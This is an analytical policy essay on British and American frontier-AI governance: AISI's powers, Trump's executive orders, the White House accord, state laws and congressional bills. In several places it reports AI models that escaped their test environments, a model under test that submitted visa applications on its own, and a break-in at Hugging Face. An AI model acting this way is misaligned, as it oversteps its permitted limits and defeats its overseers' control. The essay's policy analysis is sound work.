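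The history is accurate but incomplete, and it supports his critics at least as well. The Factory Act of 1833 created the inspectorate and let inspectors enter any mill while it was working, question people under oath and issue binding rules. Earlier factory laws had failed because they set duties but provided nobody to enforce them, whereas Britain in 2026 has a body of experts with no duties to enforce.

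On the same day, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that AI would be "as consequential as the steam engine or internet", and possibly more so. He also said the government "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks of their products. Sunak had made the same point three years earlier.

Burnham went further on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He said recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with little or no human involvement, "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He added that AI had reached "the tipping point" at which it could begin to do serious harm. He was relying on advice from AISI, which believed, but was not certain, that capabilities could outrun the ability to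 oversee them.

As a remedy, Burnham wants the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" at a summit in November 2027, during Britain's presidency. The Prime Minister's Office listed four guardrails for the compact. People must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. And AI should serve science and medicine while staying out of the hands of "bad actors". Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that when the MPs asked about a British AI bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come first. He accepted that governments might have to start introducing safeguards before the summit, but he gave no timetable for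 a bill. Within a week, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, had rejected the idea that a domestic law could eliminate the risks.

The warnings became graver while the commitment to legislate weakened. In July 2024 ministers intended to develop a law for the most powerful models. By October 2026 they said they would legislate "wherever necessary", and by the end of November a national law had to wait for an agreement among governments that disagree about whether AI needs guardrails.

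### What AISI can do without a statute

Ministers rest their case on AISI. It has more than 100 technical specialists and, according to ABC News, an annual budget about eight times the roughly $10 million its American counterpart receives. Few would dispute its expertise, but its legal position has hardly changed since 2023. It belongs to the government, no statute defines its powers, and neither of Kyle's two reforms has been carried out.

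While a company is developing a model, AISI can ask to test it, but the company can refuse. If AISI does test the model and finds a danger, it can tell the company and suggest a remedy. If the two disagree about how serious the danger is, the company decides whether to release the model. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the public and private assessments differ.

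Ministers' own account suggests that they have to keep negotiating for access. Narayan told Parliament in October that the government had been working with developers and the US government "to retain access" for AISI to the most powerful models before release. The talks had run from a gathering the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland to the United Nations General Assembly in New York. They succeeded, and AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This is good evidence that cooperation works when both sides want it to. But if the government had a legal right to test the models, it would not have needed to spend weeks persuading companies and a foreign government to let it continue.

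In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan appealed to developers: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." The same gap explains why this was only an appeal. In the EU, the Commission could order the model withdrawn, but a British minister has no equivalent power over frontier models.

### The government's case for waiting

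One argument for delay is that the risks are poorly understood. AISI is unsure whether AI capabilities will advance faster than the ability to control them, and officials will struggle to write a rule if they cannot say which property of a model makes it dangerous. Business Quarter points out that a threshold based on today's leading systems can quickly go out of date, while a broad definition may cover businesses that pose little risk. Mistakes are also harder to correct in a statute than in guidance, because ministers have to find time in Parliament to amend it.

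Ministers can also argue that the summer's incidents did not obviously call for a new law. Narayan told Parliament that they all arose in testing or development, in some cases with safeguards deliberately reduced. Existing advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, together with thorough monitoring, "would have almost certainly prevented" them. AISI also had an incident, in a test that allowed internet access by design. It stopped the work, investigated and published the results. If poor security practice caused the incidents, improving it may be the quickest way to prevent more.

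A government that builds an expert institution before legislating can later write a law that its own staff know how to apply. The EU passed its law first and began enforcing it with 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. Companies may also speak more freely to scientists who cannot fine them. If Parliament turned AISI into a regulator, companies' lawyers would probably review every conversation, and the institute might learn less than it does now.

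Ministers deny that AI is unregulated in Britain. In their reply of 20 November to the human rights committee, they stressed the role of the specialist regulators. Banks, employers and hospitals that use AI remain subject to data protection, equality and consumer law, whether or not a frontier bill passes. Ministers have also legislated on particular harms, and Narayan takes credit for a ban on using AI to create intimate images of women and girls without their consent. He has said he would not pass a bill for its own sake, but he evidently accepts AI legislation that addresses a specific harm.

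### The case for a narrow bill

Much of this is persuasive against a large AI act, but less so against a short one of the kind Kyle described. A short act could require developers to let AISI test their most capable models before release and to report serious incidents within a fixed time. Parliament could impose both duties without first deciding how dangerous the models are, and both would supply evidence that ministers say they are waiting for. That evidence may take a long time to arrive if the government relies on companies to volunteer it.

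The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of both powers among ten gaps in the British system. It found no independent verification of developers' safety claims, no controls on models that a company uses only internally, no requirement to produce evidence of safety before release and no power to halt a deployment. It also found too little protection for whistleblowers and too few safeguards for open-weight models, which anyone can download and which cannot be recalled after release. The remaining gaps concern liability for harm and the lack of an official definition of acceptable risk.

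The MPs argue from economics as well as from the risk of catastrophe. Citing OECD estimates, they say that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output over the next decade if people trust it enough to use it, and that the recent incidents have damaged that trust. South Korea's government gave much the same reason for its Basic Act. The committee wants more than a narrow bill because it thinks no single approach would be enough. It thinks Britain may also need a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, new criminal offences and an international convention.

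The human rights committee wants a wide-ranging AI bill and a single independent statutory body to oversee the technology. It argues that existing law is fragmented and deals poorly with risks along the supply chain. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued in 2024 that AISI's work would have little effect unless it belonged to a statutory system that could require access to models. OpenAI supports binding British rules for the few organisations that build the most capable models, which weakens the claim that such rules would drive developers away. Some peers want emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, according to *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026). More than 70 MPs and peers have asked for a ban on superintelligence.

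In February 2024, Conservative ministers set conditions for introducing a bill, which concerned voluntary measures, existing powers and a targeted rule. These conditions are still a useful test. They do not bind Labour, but by the autumn of 2026 its ministers had gone a long way towards meeting them. Narayan had said that the state could not rely solely on the companies, and the government's spokesperson had said that the existing framework might not always be enough. However, ministers had not accepted that anyone had found the targeted rule.

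Rights to test models and to be told of incidents are the best candidates for legislation. They would add little burden for a company that already works with AISI, and they would bind one that later decided to stop. Companies might become less candid, but Parliament could require access without giving the institute power to punish them for what it finds. A power to halt a release is harder to justify at present, because an official who used it would have to say how much risk is too much, and the committee's list shows that Britain has not decided that.

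### The money, and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

In place of an AI bill, the government has spent money, set up new bodies and amended a bill on another subject. These are the main sums ministers announced or cited in 2026.

| Purpose | Sum | Source |
|---|---|---|
| An AI biosecurity programme, and a capability to respond to incidents involving AI agents | £115 million | Narayan |
| Cyber security of public services, under the Government Cyber Action Plan | £210 million | Narayan |
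| Cyber resilience in the wider economy | £90 million over three years | Narayan |
| Testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils | £500 million in the Budget, on top of £200 million at the last Spending Review | Prime Minister's Office |

Some of these sums may overlap, so adding them up could mislead. Most of the money goes on protecting potential victims of AI, and relatively little on checking the models themselves. Some of it paid for two pilot programmes in which officials used AI to find and address 1,352 weaknesses in the software of 18 departments. Burnham has also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs, and a taskforce under Lord Vallance that reports to Burnham. Officials are planning how to respond if AI agents cause serious harm, and are exploring whether British-made hardware could help verify developers' claims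 about their systems.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the UK's nearest thing to legislation on frontier AI. It tightens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centres and managed IT providers, and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. On 19 October 2026 the government tabled an amendment on AI. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring.

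Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause much more broadly. She argues that if an energy company used an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier wherever it was based, and ministers could then inspect the developer, require tests and impose sanctions. She objects that the government introduced such a broad power at the last substantive stage for amendments, with perhaps a single day for scrutiny. She also fears that regulation will delay Britain's access to models it cannot build itself. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States.

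Both accounts of the clause can be true if it gives ministers a broadly worded power that they intend, for now, to use narrowly. Smith's complaint about scrutiny is then strong, and it also supports a proper AI bill, which Parliament could debate from the beginning. Her figures on delay are weaker evidence against legislation. Britain has delays without an AI statute, so at least some of them must have other causes.

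Even on the broad reading, the clause would cover a developer because an essential service depends on its model. Unlike the EU's rules, it would not cover a company just for building one of the most capable models in the world. Business Quarter reports that Burnham acknowledged that the bill does not fully address the wider challenges of AI. Ministers will set out the details of the new power in secondary legislation after consulting the industry.

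## The White House: a new era managed by executive order and industry agreement

Most of the companies whose models Britain wants to test are American, and the United States has no federal statute on frontier AI either. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* quotes Representative Lori Trahan's complaint that "no federal agency has clear authority to step in when something goes wrong." Joe Biden and Donald Trump both described AI as the start of something new and acted mainly without Congress. Binding American rules for the most capable models have come from states, mainly California and New York, and the White House has spent much of the past year trying to have such laws overridden.

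### Biden's reporting duty

Biden signed his main order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he described AI as having "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril". Much of the order assigned tasks to federal agencies, but section 4.2 applied to private companies. Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the protection of the model's weights, and the results of adversarial tests. The threshold was lower, at 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

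Biden based this duty on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the government direct industry towards military needs. The Commerce Department had long used the Act to survey defence suppliers, and Biden's lawyers treated frontier developers as another industry that national security depended on. Critics thought this stretched a wartime supply law too far. Even on Biden's reading, the duty only required companies to answer questions, so a company could report an alarming test result and still release the model the next day.

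In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but had not finished it when Trump took office. He revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, ending the first federal reporting duty for frontier models after less than fifteen months. Three days later he signed another order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which directed officials to review what their predecessors had done under Biden's order and undo anything that stood in the way of American dominance in AI.

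### From removing rules to reviewing models

For more than a year the new administration treated regulation as the chief danger. The White House lists among its achievements an AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for the removal of "onerous regulations", and an order the same month against ideological bias in the models that federal agencies use. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which describes a "technological revolution" still in its earliest days and a race with adversaries to lead it. Trump used this claim as a reason to leave developers alone, though Brussels had used a similar one to justify regulating them early.

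Trump's order of 2 June 2026 on advanced AI and security partly reversed his earlier hands-off approach. Scientific American's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* called it a fundamental shift, although everything it asks of developers is voluntary. According to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands On AI Oversight* (2026), the White House pulled an earlier draft on 21 May after Trump reportedly worried that it would hold American companies back in competition with Chinese models. That draft would have asked developers to share their most capable models with the government for up to 90 days before release, compared with up to 30 days in the signed order.

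According to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026), the order has two main parts. One strengthens the government's own cyber security, and the other concerns what the order calls "covered frontier models".

1. Federal agencies devise a set of classified tests, and use the results to decide how capable a model must be to count as covered. Defense One (2026) lists the White House science office, the standards institute NIST and the cyber security agency CISA among those responsible.
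2. A developer that thinks its model might qualify can ask the government to check.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government early access for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners" who also get the model early.

The agencies had until 1 August to define a covered model and design this framework, according to TechTarget. The order is mainly about hacking. With early access to a model, a bank or power company can look for weaknesses in its own software before an attacker does.

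The duty Biden imposed depended on training compute, which a company can calculate for itself, while Trump's depends on what the model can do, which is a more direct measure of the danger. But because the tests are classified, outsiders cannot check whether the government has set them sensibly, and a developer may not know whether its model is covered until it asks. Staffing is also a problem. The order relies partly on the US Tech Force, which the administration launched in December 2025 to recruit cyber specialists, and Defense One reports that the programme had taken on just ten people by late May.

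### The Era of Super Intelligence

The order of 29 September 2026 makes a much larger claim but changes much less. Its subtitle is "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", and it directs agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence". Trump had tried out the new name at the United Nations a week earlier, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence. Stanciuc reports that 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super", and that the order cites no other consultation.

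The White House objects to the old name, "artificial intelligence", because it implies that the tools merely copy human thinking. The computer scientist John McCarthy coined the term in 1955, in a proposal for a summer workshop, and it does fit awkwardly with systems that outperform people at many tasks. But researchers already use "superintelligence" for systems well beyond today's frontier. By giving that name to every AI system, the administration has made it harder for its own officials to discuss the more advanced kind.

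Under the order, "super intelligence" means whatever federal law already defines as AI. The definition in the US Code covers machine-based systems that "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Existing rules, contracts and grants keep the old wording, and the rest of the order applies only as far as the law allows. NIST complied by the following afternoon, changing the title of its general web page on AI, which dates from 2017, to *Super intelligence*.

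Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a new definition for Congress and advise whether it should replace the one in the statute. This could be the most important part of the order, because a definition that separated frontier models from ordinary software would give Congress a basis for legislation. It is unclear whether Kratsios met the deadline, and any draft he sent seems to have attracted no press attention in the following week. Even a finished draft would have no legal effect until Congress enacted it.

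The June 2026 order is closer than the September order to what other governments mean by a new stage. It singles out a small class of models based on their capabilities, while the September order declares a new era without limiting it to particular models.

### Six companies and four layers of control

On the day he renamed the technology, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but declined to sign.

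The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). First, the company monitors each model's capabilities and alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intend) during training and after release, and tries to stop the model from breaking into computer systems. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any faults. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers.

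This resembles the way large companies check their financial accounts. Its merit is that people with different loyalties look at the same problem, so an engineer who wants to ship a product is not the only judge of whether it is safe. Because the controls start during training, the accord also covers unreleased models, whereas it is unclear whether the EU's AI Act does. By then Meta, like OpenAI and Anthropic before it, had disclosed that its models had reached beyond their test environments.

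The accord carries no penalties, and in September it had no timetable. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to manage the new relationship, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. His vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*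 (2026). The Force answers to Trump and his chief of staff. According to Stan, it had no statutory authority and no budget in early October.

The Force's first action came after a model being tested at Anthropic submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. The Force told AI companies to report rogue behaviour and correct it immediately. In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) calls this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. The Force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate late reports, half-hearted fixes or "a failure to take responsibility". They did not explain what they would do to a company that ignored them, and the Force has no power of its own to punish one.

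The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for working out how the government should handle the technology. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force asked the president's council of science advisers to assess risks to cyber security and critical infrastructure, risks in biology and other fields with both civilian and military uses, and the problem of keeping models under control. Michael is to build a system through which developers warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's safeguards). The Force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account cited from Bloomberg in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

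On 3 December the Force and the six companies set dates for the accord's commitments. By 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the companies "will aim" to meet the commitments, and that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls are supposed to monitor.

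An auditor also needs standards to audit against. A company's accountants apply accounting standards that the company did not write, but here each developer writes its own, and under this timetable it hires its auditor a month before it has to have them. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards, which would help. Communication with the Force will go through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

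Clayton may go further and let the industry set up its own regulator for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). He used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees one such regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. That regulator can fine brokers or expel them from the business because Congress required most brokers to join and gave the commission power over its rules. Without a statute, an AI version could expel a member but couldn't stop it from operating.

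### Whether a new model needs approval

Legally, a developer needs no federal approval to release a frontier model. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the June order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, and neither the accord nor the Force adds any. The administration asks the developer of a covered model for up to 30 days of access and expects it to report incidents promptly. From the end of the year, it will also expect the developer to have an auditor.

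Companies may find it hard to refuse, because the officials asking for cooperation have other powers over them. The Pentagon buys AI systems. Ferguson's FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that escaped their test environments, and he was present when both companies signed the accord. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. It also suggests that the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

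If companies come to treat the review as compulsory, the country will have something like licensing without the usual protections. A licensing statute would set a standard for developers to meet and a process for appealing against refusals. Under an informal understanding, developers have neither, and the public cannot tell whether officials cleared a model because it was safe or because they favoured its maker. Some legislators now want to give the government formal power to block releases.

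### Speed, China and cooperation

The administration's best argument is speed. The EU took more than five years to go from proposal to enforceable rules for frontier models. The White House obtained the accord within weeks of the summer's incidents, and the accord had dates attached about nine weeks later. If it turns out badly, the parties can rewrite it at their next meeting. A statute drafted in 2023 would probably have left out models that escape during testing, as the European one may have.

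Rivalry with China is the reason Trump gives most often. A rule that delays American models does not slow Chinese ones, and because new models appear every few months, a 90-day wait could erase much of a developer's lead. The cut from 90 days to 30 shows that the administration weighed this risk against security. The argument is weaker against duties that cause no delay. A company can report a break-in to the government without postponing a release, and secure weights are harder for a foreign rival to steal.

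The argument for keeping AISI free of regulatory powers, that companies speak more openly to people who cannot punish them, also applies to the accord. American intelligence agencies can offer developers knowledge of hostile states in return. The accord also includes a promise of outside audits of frontier developers' safety controls, which no American legislature has required, including in the California and New York statutes.

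However, companies are free to leave the accord, and two of the largest AI companies never joined. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of it as "nonbinding". Companies will have the most incentive to break it when a rival is about to release a better model, which is also when the controls matter most. The executive orders are no more secure, because a president can revoke them, as Trump did with the order that contained Biden's reporting duty.

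One existing law might make the accord partly enforceable. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has long treated a broken public promise, such as a false privacy policy, as deception. If a company announced that an independent auditor had checked its controls when none had, the commission could plausibly bring a case. A company that missed a date it had "aimed" to meet would be much harder to pursue. The commission would also have to show that the broken promise mattered to the company's customers. Its power to bring such cases comes from a statute that Congress passed more than a century ago, as does its power to demand documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, which the Force lacks.

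The administration's use of executive orders and industry agreements is a good start, but there is less evidence that the arrangement would survive a company's refusal to cooperate or a change of president. The only American rules for frontier developers designed to withstand either are state laws.

### California and New York

In September 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). A year earlier he had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have made developers carry out safety tests and build in a way to shut a model down. SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. A large frontier developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and then follow it. It must also publish a report when it releases a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The Act protects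 employees who raise concerns. Most leading American developers have their headquarters in California, but the law would matter even if they didn't, because few could afford to stop doing business there.

SB 53 also requires large developers to send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, including models that are not on sale.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, just over a week after Trump's order against state AI laws. Hochul and the legislature agreed to rewrite much of the act on California's model, but its deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than California's, and it creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

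| | White House accord | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Signed 29 September 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Safety plan | Roadmap by 31 December 2026, internal standards by 31 January 2027 | Published framework, which the developer must follow | Published framework, which the developer must follow |
| Outside auditor | Hired by 31 December 2026 | Not required | Not required |
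| Serious incidents | No deadline in the accord; the Force separately demands prompt reports | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

These penalties are small for companies of this size, but a state attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its own published framework, while no official can sue directly over a breach of the accord.

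### The attempt to override the states

Pre-emption rests on the Constitution, which makes federal law supreme over conflicting state law. Congress can also expressly forbid states by statute to legislate on a subject. An executive order cannot override state law by itself, so Trump's December 2025 order tries to pressure the states by other means.

The executive order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered onerous. States on that list could lose part of their federal broadband money. The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to consider whether federal rules they already administer, or could write, would override state ones. It called for Congress to pass a single "minimally burdensome" national standard that would leave some state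 laws in place, including those on child safety and on a state government's own use of AI.

Each method that avoids Congress has a weakness. The order suggests the task force could argue in its lawsuits that some state laws unconstitutionally regulate commerce beyond the state's borders. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs whose meat is sold there, although farmers in other states raise nearly all of them. The threat to withhold broadband money may worry a poor rural state more than California. An agency can override state law only if Congress has given it power over the subject, which is doubtful for AI safety.

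In the order, Trump warned that a patchwork of 50 state regimes would be especially hard on start-ups, and that complaint still deserves an answer. A model is the same product in every state, and a developer cannot sensibly build a separate one for each. If several large states imposed conflicting tests, the strictest would in effect govern the whole country, although most Americans would have no vote on it. A national rule is the natural solution, and many people who want stricter regulation would agree.

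The complaint about a patchwork is so far exaggerated when applied to the frontier laws, though. New York copied much of California's text, and both states direct their main duties at very large developers, so neither law affects start-ups much. California officials may also accept an equivalent federal incident report in place of the state's own. The complaint is more accurate for the many state laws on particular uses of AI, such as hiring decisions, because those laws differ from one another and apply to small firms.

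Congress has been reluctant to override state AI laws. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing them as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The White House sent Congress recommendations for a unified federal approach in March 2026. A House proposal to override state laws for three years followed in June, the month of Trump's order on advanced AI. Congress had not enacted it by early December.

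A three-year pause is more modest than a ten-year one, and there is a reasonable case for it. It would give Congress time to write a national law without 50 legislatures passing more laws of their own, and states could act again if Congress failed. But three years is a long time in AI. About three years passed between the British paper that described AI agents as often stuck in loops and AISI's advice that companies were using AI to build their next models.

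The length matters less than what Congress offers in exchange. If a federal law replaced SB 53 and the RAISE Act with the same duties, developers would have one set of rules and the public would lose nothing. If it cancelled them and created no duties, a developer whose model escaped during a test would no longer have to tell California within 15 days or New York within 72 hours. The developer would face only the accord, which it could leave, and a demand from a Force that cannot fine it. An administration that wants a single national standard has a stronger case if it first proposes what that standard should require of the companies that signed its accord.

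## Legislators who want power to block or ban the most advanced models

The administration has not proposed a national standard, but members of Congress have begun drafting one. By early December 2026, there were three bills that would let the federal government stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, a power no American official has under the White House accord. A smaller group of legislators in Washington and London wants to make it a crime to build superintelligence.

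### From disclosure to a power to block

The first version of the FRONTIER Act was mainly a disclosure bill. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan. Developers' duties depended on their size and included independent audits, incident reports and "model cards", short documents describing a model and its known limits. In a statement from his office, Obernolte said that regulation had to keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation".

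The U.S. House of Representatives' text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defined a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model would contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill gave developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Three of the four kinds of incident required no actual harm. The bill also created a public register of the larger frontier developers and required them to tell the Commerce Department who ultimately owned them. But the commentary complains that the government could "still only act on large events".

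That limit looked worse once the break-in at Hugging Face became known. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on keeping models contained during testing and pressed for a committee vote in September (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). On 16 September, ten House members, three of them Republicans, sent the chamber's leaders a letter calling the summer's incidents "warning shots" and asking that the House take up bills already waiting (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

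Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. The new version would let the government block a model and would no longer override stronger state laws. Obernolte has not put his name to it.

### Three bills compared

The other two bills are the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. In all three bills, a new regulator within the Commerce Department would set up a system for evaluating advanced AI. The table draws on the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

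| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Advanced models | Frontier models, including those a company uses only internally | Advanced models |
| Who tests them | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| Federal safety standards | None that bind | Binding | Set through licensing |
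| Approval before release | No licence, but the government can block a model | No licence, but a model must meet the standards and the government can block it | Licence required |
| Who can halt a model | The federal government | The commerce secretary | The federal government |
| Republican sponsor | None | Celeste Maloy of Utah | None |

A licence requirement and a power to block can lead to the same decision, but they differ when the government does nothing. Under a power to block, a developer can release its model unless officials act in time, whereas a licence requirement keeps the model unreleased until they approve it. MONITOR's licence requirement therefore gives the public more protection when the regulator is overstretched, but also delays safe models along with dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does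 through its reviews.

FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three. It sets no binding standards, so Congress would not have to define "safe" in advance, which nobody can yet do very precisely. But a developer could spend a great deal on a model without knowing what would lead officials to block it.

SAFE is the broadest proposal. Evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally as well as before release, so the bill would cover unreleased models used internally, whose status under the EU's AI Act is in doubt. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties such as Hugging Face. A separate draft from a House Democrat would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

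Under SAFE, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of its other measures would start 18 months later. Companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs described the emergency power as "targeted", for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Maloy made a more conservative case for the bill, saying that companies should show "they've done their homework" before wide release and that the bill would give them clear rules while leaving Utah free to add its own.

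A draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers, and that leaked in October, set a test for when officials could block a model, using figures like those in the July FRONTIER Act. The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government stop a launch if the model posed a risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion of damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

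Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that this draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act of July, and arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than under existing law. Although the draft created a new power to block models, a court may well conclude that a statute saying when officials may intervene bars them from intervening in other cases. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

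Numerical thresholds make a regulator's decisions easier to predict and to challenge. But nobody can measure in advance how many people an untested model might kill, so the dispute becomes how likely the harm has to be. SAFE leaves that judgement to standards the government would write later. Those standards could improve as testing improves, but Congress would be delegating the hardest decision in the bill.

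### How SAFE would limit the pace of AI research

Most proposals for regulating frontier AI deal with one model at a time, but SAFE also covers how quickly one model follows another. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, require a company to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to developing frontier models. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues call SAFE the first bill to address pacing and recursive self-improvement directly.

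Suppose a developer's best model can complete software tasks that take a skilled person a week. CAISI could accept a limit under which, for the next six months, the company trained no model capable of month-long tasks. The limit could instead apply to inputs, such as the training compute for the next model or the number of AI agents working on it.

Inputs are easier to control than capabilities, because a company knows how much compute it will use before it trains a model but learns what the model can do only afterward. But a limit on inputs is also easier to evade, because a better training method can produce a more capable model with the same amount of compute. CAISI would probably need limits on both inputs and capabilities, and access to the company's records to check them.

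The oversight power targets research that AI systems carry out themselves. While people do the research, the supply of good researchers limits its speed. If AI systems can take over, each model could help build the next one sooner, and testers might still be examining one model when its successor was finished. CAISI could require people to approve each major experiment or each change to a training method. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

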